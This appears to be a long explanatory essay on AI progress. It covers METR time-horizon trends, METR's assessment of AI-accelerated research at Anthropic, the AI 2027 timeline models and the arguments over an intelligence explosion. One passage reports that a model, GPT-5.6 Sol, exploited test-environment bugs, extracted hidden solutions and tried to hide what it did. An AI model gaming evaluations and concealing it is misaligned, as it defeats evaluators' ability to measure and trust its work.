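| Claude Opus 4.5 (original tasks) | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 11 |
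| Claude Opus 4.6 (first estimate) | February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 14 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours | at least 4 |

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's 80% horizon, 27 minutes, was about the same as that of older models. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the January revision, thought that the 80% horizon had stagnated after GPT-4, risen quickly and then returned to its earlier slope after o3. If that is right, the acceleration in reliable work was over by the middle of 2025.

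Mythos Preview makes this unlikely. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours, nearly four times that of Opus 4.6 two months earlier. Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had expected more. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he calculated that about 6 hours would amount to six months of progress in two. But over the three years from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon doubled about every 4.3 months and the 50% horizon at least every 4.6, so the stricter measure grew roughly as fast as the looser one.

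### Where the tasks run out

METR marks any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, so one or two lucky successes can change the estimate a lot. People had timed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated how long the others take.

GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was also hard to measure because the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. METR's estimate ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours depending on how it treated those attempts, and it trusted neither figure. The two figures differ by over four doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace.

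METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September on only five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and a task that involved judging conceptual arguments. The longer task set that Kinniment and colleagues published in November extended the trend, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months, close to the pace of 2024 and 2025. Estimates from different task sets aren't strictly comparable, but they show no sign that doublings have become much shorter since then.

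### Did the models speed up, or did the tasks get easier?

Going from 5-minute to 10-minute tasks may be easier for AI than going from 5-hour to 10-hour tasks. If so, a model that improved steadily would seem to speed up and slow down. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used the data to estimate how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, rather than assuming that it rises evenly with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

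This correction makes the acceleration look larger. The best models took from early 2023 to late 2024 to go from 4 to 40 minutes, the easier tenfold increase. They then went from 40 minutes to nearly 5 hours, most of the next, harder tenfold increase, in about a year.

The doubling time also depends on how researchers time the tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, horizons doubled about every 70 days. Their own tasks gave 143 days for models from 2024. SWE-bench uses the time an engineer who already knows the code would need, which may underestimate how long the easier problems take. The doubling time depends on both the models and the tasks, so it isn't a constant of AI progress.

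A change is more convincing if it also appears in other measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined Epoch's own index, the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted the results of models from the following six months. This is a fairer test than the one Ge and colleagues gave their S-curve.

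The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Since the ECI behaves roughly like a logarithm, each straight line corresponds to exponential growth. Several other upward-bending curves did almost as well, so Epoch couldn't determine the exact shape of the trend.

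Progress on WeirdML showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace could have gone unnoticed.

The measures that sped up all involve programming or mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. This allows developers to train models by reinforcement learning, in which models try many solutions and training strengthens whatever worked. Models' level of ability can be very different in other kinds of work. METR (2026) found that time horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

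If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, it could be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* argues that companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but that these increases must slow once it becomes a large part. The essay predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, and in one of its scenarios the doubling time returned to seven months by the end of 2026. METR's November figure shows no slowdown, but it is an average over many months, so it would be slow to show one.

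### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to thezvi, a newsletter that quotes the assessment, Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews with key employees, but refused a small number of requests.

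The main result is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI, its version of the ECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In terms of the gap ratio, gaining the same number of points now takes about 53% as long. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's comparison that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

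METR's overall judgement is less precise than the AECI result. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. That earlier period already includes the first year of reasoning models, so if METR is right, Anthropic has sped up again since the acceleration that Epoch found.

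**Why progress sped up.** CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the 1.9-fold speedup, so without it Anthropic would have sped up by a factor of only about 1.2. METR stresses that the 80% is very uncertain, and thinks other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, wasn't the cause. Anthropic was still using more compute each year, but that growth hadn't sped up enough to explain the change.

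AI mainly assisted researchers and didn't replace them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because money also pays for staff, data and experiments. But it competes with the 80% estimate, unless much of the extra money was spent on running AI assistants, in which case the two explanations overlap.

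**How far to trust the 1.9.** Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers can see the AECI trend but not much of what persuaded METR about its causes. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions as a way to avoid providing "a roadmap for others to go faster". He agreed that AI was speeding up research but thought it was hard to say by how much.

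METR's judgement still deserves some weight, because the result surprised its own researchers. According to METR's summary (reposted in German by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*), they had reasons to doubt a large acceleration, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on compute. Team members still disagreed to some extent after seeing the evidence.

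The staff polls add little. In informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that this was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because employees put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company as much. The AECI supports the second reason, since progress hadn't sped up by anywhere near a factor of 12.

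A more serious doubt is that Anthropic may have been catching up rather than speeding up. METR warns that the company's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make any later growth look fast. Todd pointed out in the spring that Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index, and Naam thinks much of its acceleration came from closing that gap. According to Marcus, Mythos Preview was not far above the trend on Epoch's public index, which covers models from every company. A company that moves from second place to first can improve faster for a year even if the best model in the world improves no faster than before.

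thezvi believes the acceleration is real but grants that someone who looks only at the public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading hard to defend. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an estimate of 1.7, and METR later got 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

The estimated acceleration also depends on where the break is placed. In the figures Anthropic had published for Mythos Preview in the spring, a break at Opus 4.5 meant its index went from rising 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.9 times as fast. With a break at Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, the rate went from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.3 times as fast. The second estimate is based on a rise over about two months, which is too short to establish a trend. METR's estimate of 1.9 times is much more reliable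 because it covers a full year after the break.

METR could also have underestimated the acceleration. It lists signs that some growth rates have risen further recently, and cases in which the AECI grew more slowly than the models' practical effects. The signs of recent increases would be direct evidence that the rate keeps rising, but so much is redacted that outsiders can't judge how strong that evidence is.

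### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

Ramez Naam, a writer and technology investor, argues that none of these trends describes ordinary work. In September, OpenAI published monthly figures for January to July on how often AI completed tasks of different lengths for its own researchers, and extended them in November. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period. Naam calculates from these data an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for faulty tools and unclear or impossible tasks.

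For comparison, Naam converts the models' ECI scores into METR horizons, counting every five points as a doubling of the horizon. The results are about 9 hours for OpenAI, or 33 times the horizon at OpenAI, and about 6 hours for Google, or 41 times the horizon at Google. The gap with the original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, is more than a hundredfold.

Much of the gap could come from whose working time is measured. The professionals METR times are new to the code they work on. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems to contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI models' results matched the contractors' times. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 9 hours would take an OpenAI researcher between 30 minutes and an hour and three-quarters. That leaves a gap of two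 to seven times, which the messiness of real work could plausibly explain. Naam allows for a tenfold difference in timing and still finds the remaining gap large.

The formula for the 80% horizon suggests another reason for such low figures. In real work, a model may fail because someone gave it vague instructions or the wrong files, which can happen on short tasks as well as long ones. The success rate then falls slowly as tasks get longer, so β is small. If β were 0.3, a model with an 80% horizon of 10 minutes would have a 50% horizon of about 17 hours. The 80% figure would accurately show how much people can rely on the model without checking its work, but would be a poor guide to the hardest work the model can do.

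A constant gap between the benchmark and real work wouldn't change the shape of progress. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months each, progress on real work would trail the benchmark by a year and a half and speed up along with it. More importantly, Naam claims the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew so slowly between June and October. If that continues, the acceleration on METR's tasks will turn out to be mostly limited to tasks like them.

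However, four months is too short to judge by, since METR's trend would predict only about one doubling in that time. Researchers may also have given newer models vaguer and harder assignments as they came to trust them, which would hold down the success rate on tasks of every length. And when Kwa and colleagues split their tasks into tidier and messier halves, models did worse on the messier half but improved at a similar pace on both. But they did this in early 2025, before most of the acceleration, and a computer could score even the messier tasks.

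In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania cites Naam's chart in reply to a critic who had inferred very short timelines from METR's horizons and the ECI. The chart is good evidence that a 9-hour benchmark horizon should not be read as a 9-hour working day. To be evidence against the acceleration, it would need to cover a longer period, with tasks of similar difficulty in each month.

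### A steeper line or a curve

If the doubling time of AI progress fell once, from seven months to three or four, progress went from one exponential to a faster one. For the growth to be hyperexponential, the doubling time would have to keep falling.

METR's study of Anthropic is the best reason to think AI progress might have sped up again after the change in 2024, which would make two increases in pace within about two years. But the 2024 increase appears in the best public models from any company, while the later one appears in a single company's models, some of them unreleased. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months doesn't show a second increase among public models. Since companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, a second increase could still appear in the public models of 2027.

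Exponential and faster-than-exponential growth would be hard to tell apart at first. Suppose the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, and either keeps that pace or speeds up so that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. After a year, the horizon would be only about 43% longer in the accelerating case than in the steady one. That gap is smaller than METR's errors for a single model, which have usually been a factor of two in either direction, and larger for the latest models. After two years, the horizon would be more than 13 times as long in the accelerating case as in the steady one. Even a rough measurement could detect that difference, provided that METR had long enough tasks.

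## Does each doubling of the task length AI can handle come more easily or less?

METR's tasks are still too short to show whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before, so forecasters have to assume an answer. With research effort, including computing power, growing at a steady pace, each doubling should take less time than the last if longer tasks need few new skills, but more if they expose mistakes that are rarer and harder to fix. AI could also shorten the doublings by speeding up research, but forecasters try to model that effect separately.

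### From two working days to a working year

A horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, has to double about seven times to reach 2,000 hours, a working year. The table is based on a first doubling of four months, roughly the recent pace, and gives the number of months until the horizon reaches each length.

| Horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | Equal doublings | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
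| 32 hours | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 64 hours | 7.6 | 8 | 8.4 |
| 128 hours | 10.8 | 12 | 13.2 |
| 256 hours | 13.8 | 16 | 18.6 |
| 512 hours | 16.4 | 20 | 24.4 |
| 1,024 hours | 18.7 | 24 | 30.9 |
| 2,048 hours | 20.9 | 28 | 37.9 |

The three cases end at about 21, 28 and 38 months, but after three doublings they are still within two and a half months of each other. That gap is smaller than METR's usual error for a single model, a factor of two, which amounts to four months of progress. All three cases pass 40 hours, the work week that GPT-6 Astra can reportedly handle, a little over five months in and within about five days of one another.

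If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings add up to 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, when the horizon becomes infinite. After the same 40 months, the horizon would be about eight working years with equal doublings, and a little over one working year with lengthening ones. The date of the singularity depends heavily on how quickly the doublings shrink. It comes after 20 months if each doubling is 20% shorter than the last, after 80 months if each is 5% shorter, and after more than 33 years if each is 1% shorter.

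### How the AI 2027 forecasters built it in

In *Timelines Forecast*, part of the research behind the AI 2027 scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used this kind of curve to estimate when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that does the programming in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human research engineer.

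Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which METR had measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that every doubling takes the same time, 45% that each takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that each takes 10% more. Jurkovic gave these three cases 50%, 40% and 10%.

Lifland's median estimate for the horizon a superhuman coder would need was ten working years, though his 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings. Without help from AI in the research, they would take six years if each doubling takes the same time, three if each is faster than the last and 14 if each is slower.

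The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, replaced this model in December 2025. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) relates the horizon to effective compute instead of the date. In the shrinking case, each doubling requires a smaller proportional increase in effective compute than the one before. If one requires a tenfold increase, for example, the next requires somewhat less.

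This matters because companies can't keep expanding their computing power and research staff at the present rate. If each doubling needs 10% less growth in effective compute than the last, but effective compute also grows 10% more slowly each time, the doublings take equal time. Each doubling could therefore come more easily than the last while the task length AI can handle still grew exponentially over time.

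In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI safety, Lifland said that in the newer model he put a 90% probability on each doubling taking less time than the last, with a wide range for how quickly the times shrink. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, changed only this setting, so that every doubling took the same time. His date for an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole programming staff, moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the date was 2030, so the starting pace mattered almost as much as whether doubling times shrink.

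### Why long tasks might get easier

The main argument that each doubling will take less time than the last rests on Lifland and Kokotajlo's expectation that AI will eventually beat the best humans at tasks of every length. Such an AI would succeed more than half the time however long the task was, so it would have no finite 50% horizon. Exponential growth can't reach infinity in finite time, so the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point. Lifland thinks this speedup is more likely to be gradual than sudden.

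METR's formula, in which β sets how steeply success falls with task length, shows how this could happen. Suppose a model succeeds at 98% of one-minute tasks, and developers lower β in equal steps without changing that figure. The 50% horizon is 2.5 hours at β = 0.8, 13 hours at 0.6, about 370 hours at 0.4, and about 4,000 working years at 0.2. At zero it is infinite. Steady progress at maintaining performance on longer tasks would therefore make the horizon grow faster and faster, without limit.

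But this argument fits a sharp bend after twenty more years of exponential growth just as well as a bend in 2027. It also depends on how researchers define the horizon. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast and worked at METR when he recorded the interview, pointed out that METR times only the people who succeed. If one person in 10,000 can do a task, and does it in an hour, it counts as a one-hour task. An AI that managed 30% of such tasks would do far better than most people, yet its 50% horizon on them would be under an hour. An AI could therefore outperform people at every task length and still have a finite horizon by METR's measure.

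Lifland's other argument is that long tasks share skills. Planning, noticing mistakes and changing approach help with almost any long project, so an AI that can complete a hundred-year project may have little left to learn before it can complete a five-hundred-year one. Going from one-minute to five-minute tasks, however, can involve many unrelated skills. He told AXRP that he had trouble stating this argument rigorously. Lifland and Jurkovic also noted that AI had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning, so what is true of people might not be true of AI.

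METR's own tasks don't yet support the idea. In Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, the doublings that came cheaply were early ones, below 30 minutes.

The speed-up since 2024 is also only weak evidence that doublings are getting easier. It could be the start of the upward bend, but in December 2025 Kokotajlo thought it probably wasn't. Progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, where the argument about infinite horizons doesn't apply, and he thought a temporary surge in reinforcement learning was a plausible cause.

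### titotal's criticism

In 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the April forecast. The main objection was that the result depended heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last, and that the forecast gave little support for this assumption.

In the forecast, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028, whatever its starting value. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been able to do only one-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, the horizon would have reached ten working years only about five months later, compared with nearly four years later if every doubling took 4.5 months. Raising the requirement from ten working years to 1,200 would add four months if the doublings shrink and about two and a half years if they stay equal.

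Nor had anyone measured the 10%. Lifland later said that he had simply picked a ratio of 0.9 because it seemed "roughly reasonable".

The forecasters replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They accepted that some of their descriptions were unclear. For example, the case they had called exponential grew faster than exponentially once they included AI's help with research. But they still defended the view that each doubling would take less time than the last, and argued that rough models of this kind are useful.

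Lifland had already changed part of the model in May 2025, after feedback. In his revised version, doubling times shrink from the start in only 25% of simulations, and the chance that they begin to shrink rises as the horizon grows. He argued that nobody should apply the same curve to an AI with a much shorter horizon, because the reasons for it are stronger at long horizons. That answers the example of the one-second model, but it also means that past progress can't test the curve very well, because the curve is supposed to apply mainly to horizons that no AI has reached.

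This change delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by five months, and a better treatment of diminishing returns in research delayed it by another 13 months. Together with some smaller changes, they moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029.

The first year of results couldn't have settled whether doublings get easier. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025 and ignoring any speed-up from AI research, the original settings give an 80% horizon for April 2026 of 1.6 hours if each doubling takes longer than the last, 1.9 hours if all take the same time, and 2.4 hours if each takes less time. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours that month. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but the forecasters' error in the starting pace seems to have been larger than any error they could have made about whether doublings lengthen or shrink.

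### What the forecasters changed in 2026

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

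In August the group stopped relying mainly on the time horizon and instead gave most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. Nobody could say what horizon an automated coder would need, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about the shape of the curve.

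The simplest version of the new method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and its doubling time at five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. If each doubling were 10% shorter than the last, it would take 18 months, and if each were 10% longer, 25. Whether doublings get shorter or longer matters much less here than in the original forecast, which involved 16 doublings.

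The drawback is that nobody knows today's uplift well. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4 in an April survey. An error in this starting value could easily affect the result more than the choice of curve does.

The largest revision came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, which could replace all of a company's human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They inferred from the report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

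The newsletter writer Zvi agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50%. The revision depends mainly on how much AI speeds up research, so it doesn't help much in judging whether longer tasks would come more easily without that speed-up.

### Why long tasks might get harder

Also in 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why AI fails more often at long tasks. Suppose an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would need. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

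success = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. The AI completes half of the tasks of length h, a quarter of those twice as long and an eighth of those three times as long. Its 80% horizon is about a third of h, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth.

To double the horizon, developers have to halve the rate of fatal mistakes. An AI with a 16-hour horizon makes one about every 23 hours of work, while an AI with a 2,048-hour horizon makes one about every 3,000 hours.

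Rarer mistakes are harder to study. To observe 100 of them, developers would need about 2,300 hours of tasks at the beginning and about 300,000 at the end. If they have to see mistakes to fix them, each halving of the mistake rate could take longer than the last.

But Ord's model also allows each doubling to come more easily than the last. Suppose an AI learns to catch its own mistakes, and the share it catches rises from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%. The share it misses falls from 50% to 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and zero, so the horizon grows by a quarter, then a third, then a half, then doubles, and then becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth with b = 1. If each round of work instead removes the same *fraction* of the remaining mistakes, the horizon grows exponentially. The disagreement is partly about whether an AI's last few mistakes are as easy to remove as its first.

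METR's results don't quite fit a constant failure rate. A constant rate would make the 50% horizon about three times as long as the 80% horizon, but the measured ratio has been at least four and as high as 14. The models' success falls less steeply with length than Ord's formula implies. One possible reason is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so the long tasks that models complete tend to be the easier ones.

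Long tasks also take more resources to train on. If an AI gets one grade at the end of each attempt, as it often does in reinforcement learning, then doubling the length of the tasks roughly halves the number of grades it gets from the same computing power. Someone also has to design the tasks and check the results. Kokotajlo similarly said in December 2025 that building tasks and timing people on them gets exponentially more expensive as the tasks get longer, and he worried that METR would have largely given up measuring horizons by 2027.

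Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests that the difficulty of checking work may limit AI more than the length of the task. For software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, it puts the 50% horizon at around 20 times METR's figure, whereas its author had expected about four times. A factor of 20 is more than four doublings, or nearly a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. AI can apparently work productively for a very long time if it can keep testing whether it is on track.

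If developers find cheap ways to grade vaguer work, the horizon for such work could catch up quickly. In their other forecasting method, Lifland and Jurkovic considered a similar step, from projects with tests to projects with only a vague description. Lifland allowed six months for it, Jurkovic three months, and the professional forecasters they consulted 18 months.

### Which observations would decide it

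Timing the doublings is the most direct test, but it is slow. In the example that starts at 16 hours, it takes five doublings for the cases to differ by about four months, the time one doubling takes at the original pace. By then, METR would need tasks that take people around 500 hours, or three months of full-time work.

The success curve might give an earlier sign, because Lifland expects its slope, β, to fall before the horizon takes off. He thought this probably hadn't begun when METR's highest estimate was about 14 hours. But β also falls if a model becomes less reliable on short tasks, so a lower β alone would be weak evidence that the horizon is about to take off. If AI were approaching an infinite horizon, both horizons should lengthen rapidly while the ratio between them grew.

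To tell whether doublings are getting easier or companies are just trying harder, researchers would also need to know how much effective compute each doubling took. If the horizon kept doubling every four months while growth in effective compute slowed, that would be good evidence that doublings were getting easier. If companies had to increase effective compute faster and faster to keep the same pace, doublings would be getting harder. Outsiders can only estimate these figures because companies keep much of the data private.

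Finally, researchers could track whether AI falls further behind on work that is hard to check. Redwood Research estimates that time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that this gap isn't growing rapidly. Naam finds a much larger and widening gap in OpenAI's figures. If the gap keeps widening on tasks of similar difficulty, doublings are taking longer on ordinary work than on METR's benchmark, and forecasts based on the benchmark will be too early for the work companies need done.

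## Once AI does the research, does progress run away or slow down?

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, in a passage that Toby Ord quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

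Good's argument shows that improvement could continue without people. It doesn't show that each improvement would come sooner than the last, or even that the improvements would add up to much. If the first machine designs one that is 10% better, the second designs one that is 5% better than itself, and the gain keeps halving, improvement never stops, but no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

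Whether progress runs away depends on whether AI gets better at solving research problems faster than those problems get harder. Published estimates fall on both sides. AIs doing research also need computing power for experiments, and if that can't grow as fast as they do, progress looks more likely to surge and then gradually slow than to run away. How much this limits progress depends partly on how much AI can learn from each experiment.

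### When software pays for its own researchers

In the research equation used earlier for rising difficulty, technology A grows at the rate δ·S^λ·A^(−β), where S is research effort. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, and let A be the efficiency of that software. Doubling A then lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so S is proportional to A and

(dA/dt)/A = δ·A^(λ−β)

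with the fixed amount of computing power included in δ. This is the general growth equation with b = λ − β, and the same kind of loop as Kremer's, with copies of a program in place of people. Growth speeds up if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1 and slows down if they are below 1.

If λ = 1 and β = 0.8, then r = 1.25. Each time efficiency doubles, maintaining the same percentage growth rate takes 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as much research. The loop supplies twice as much, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes about 7.7 times as long as the first. If β is 1.3 instead, maintaining the growth rate takes 2.46 times as much research, but the loop still supplies only twice as much, so each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. A thousandfold gain takes about 6 times as long as the first doubling if β is 0.8, and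 about 30 times as long if β is 1.3.

The value of r determines whether growth speeds up, but not how sharply. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, r is still 1.25, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last and the whole series of doublings lasts almost twice as long. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on AI development, gives a reason to expect a low λ: the more agents and compute a company puts into a problem, the more of their work is lost or repeated.

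Ord points out that this loop increases the number of AIs rather than their intelligence, and calls the result a "labour explosion". AI could also do research on making itself smarter, and presumably would whenever that was more useful, so Ord treats the loop as roughly a lower bound.

### Estimates of r

If software and research effort have both grown steadily, researchers can estimate r by dividing software's rate of improvement by the growth rate of research effort. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, Epoch AI, 2025) uses two measures of effort. The first, a count of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language processing, gives central estimates of r above 1. The second combines OpenAI's compute spending and staff from 2022 to 2025. In natural-logarithm units, where 0.69 means one doubling a year, compute spending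 grew by 1.3 a year and staff by 0.85, while the training efficiency of language models grew by about 1.1. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort, roughly its share of research spending, effort grew by about 1.15 a year and r was about 0.96.

Paper counts leave out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came to language models from computer vision. Company figures don't include academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so adding it would raise r. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, although reasoning models may have sped it up.

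*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects other estimates of r and adds a new one. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought in 2025, put r between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated 1.2 from computer vision, and Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated 0.83 from computer chess. The table converts each central value into a gap ratio, assuming λ = 1. Its last column shows what happens if compute for experiments stays fixed and counts for two-thirds of research effort.

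| Estimate | Field | r | Range | Gap ratio | Gap ratio, compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 | 1.83 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 | 1.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 | 1.38 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 | 1.15 |
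| Eth and Davidson | Several | none given | 1–4 | 1.00 to 0.59 | 1.59 to 0.94 |

Most of the central estimates point to acceleration, but most of the ranges include a slowdown. All of the estimates come from years when people did nearly all the research and effort grew at most a few-fold a year. Ho and Whitfill doubt that the equation holds if AI suddenly multiplies the effort by thousands. The equation doesn't limit how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it predicts that enough researchers could make almost unlimited progress in five minutes.

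### Compute for experiments

Testing a new training method takes chips as well as researchers. The last column of the table assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips increases research by only 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)). This divides r by three, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below 1. Only the top of Eth and Davidson's range still gives doubling times that shrink.

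Chips could hold back research even more if labour is a poor substitute for them. Economists often describe this with the formula

R = (½·L^ρ + ½·K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where R is research output, L is labour and K is compute, each measured relative to its present level. When ρ is negative, more labour eventually stops helping. At ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of researchers would increase research by a factor of at most 2^5, or 32. Davidson reports a similar figure, about 30, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), even if the extra researchers are superintelligent.

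The limit falls from about 1,000 at ρ = −0.1 to only 4 at ρ = −0.5. Davidson quotes Epoch AI as saying that there is no good estimate of ρ for AI research. The ratio of researchers to compute has changed by orders of magnitude during the history of AI without either becoming a hard limit, which is some evidence against a strongly negative ρ.

Better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If training a model of a given quality takes half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality, so K in effect grows along with A. This would restore much of the lost r. It helps less if researchers have to test ideas in training runs nearly as large as the biggest ones, because a company has enough compute for only a few of those, however efficient its software is.

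Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this directly, for example by randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and measuring how much they improve the software. They also want to know how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Few organisations could afford the largest of these tests.

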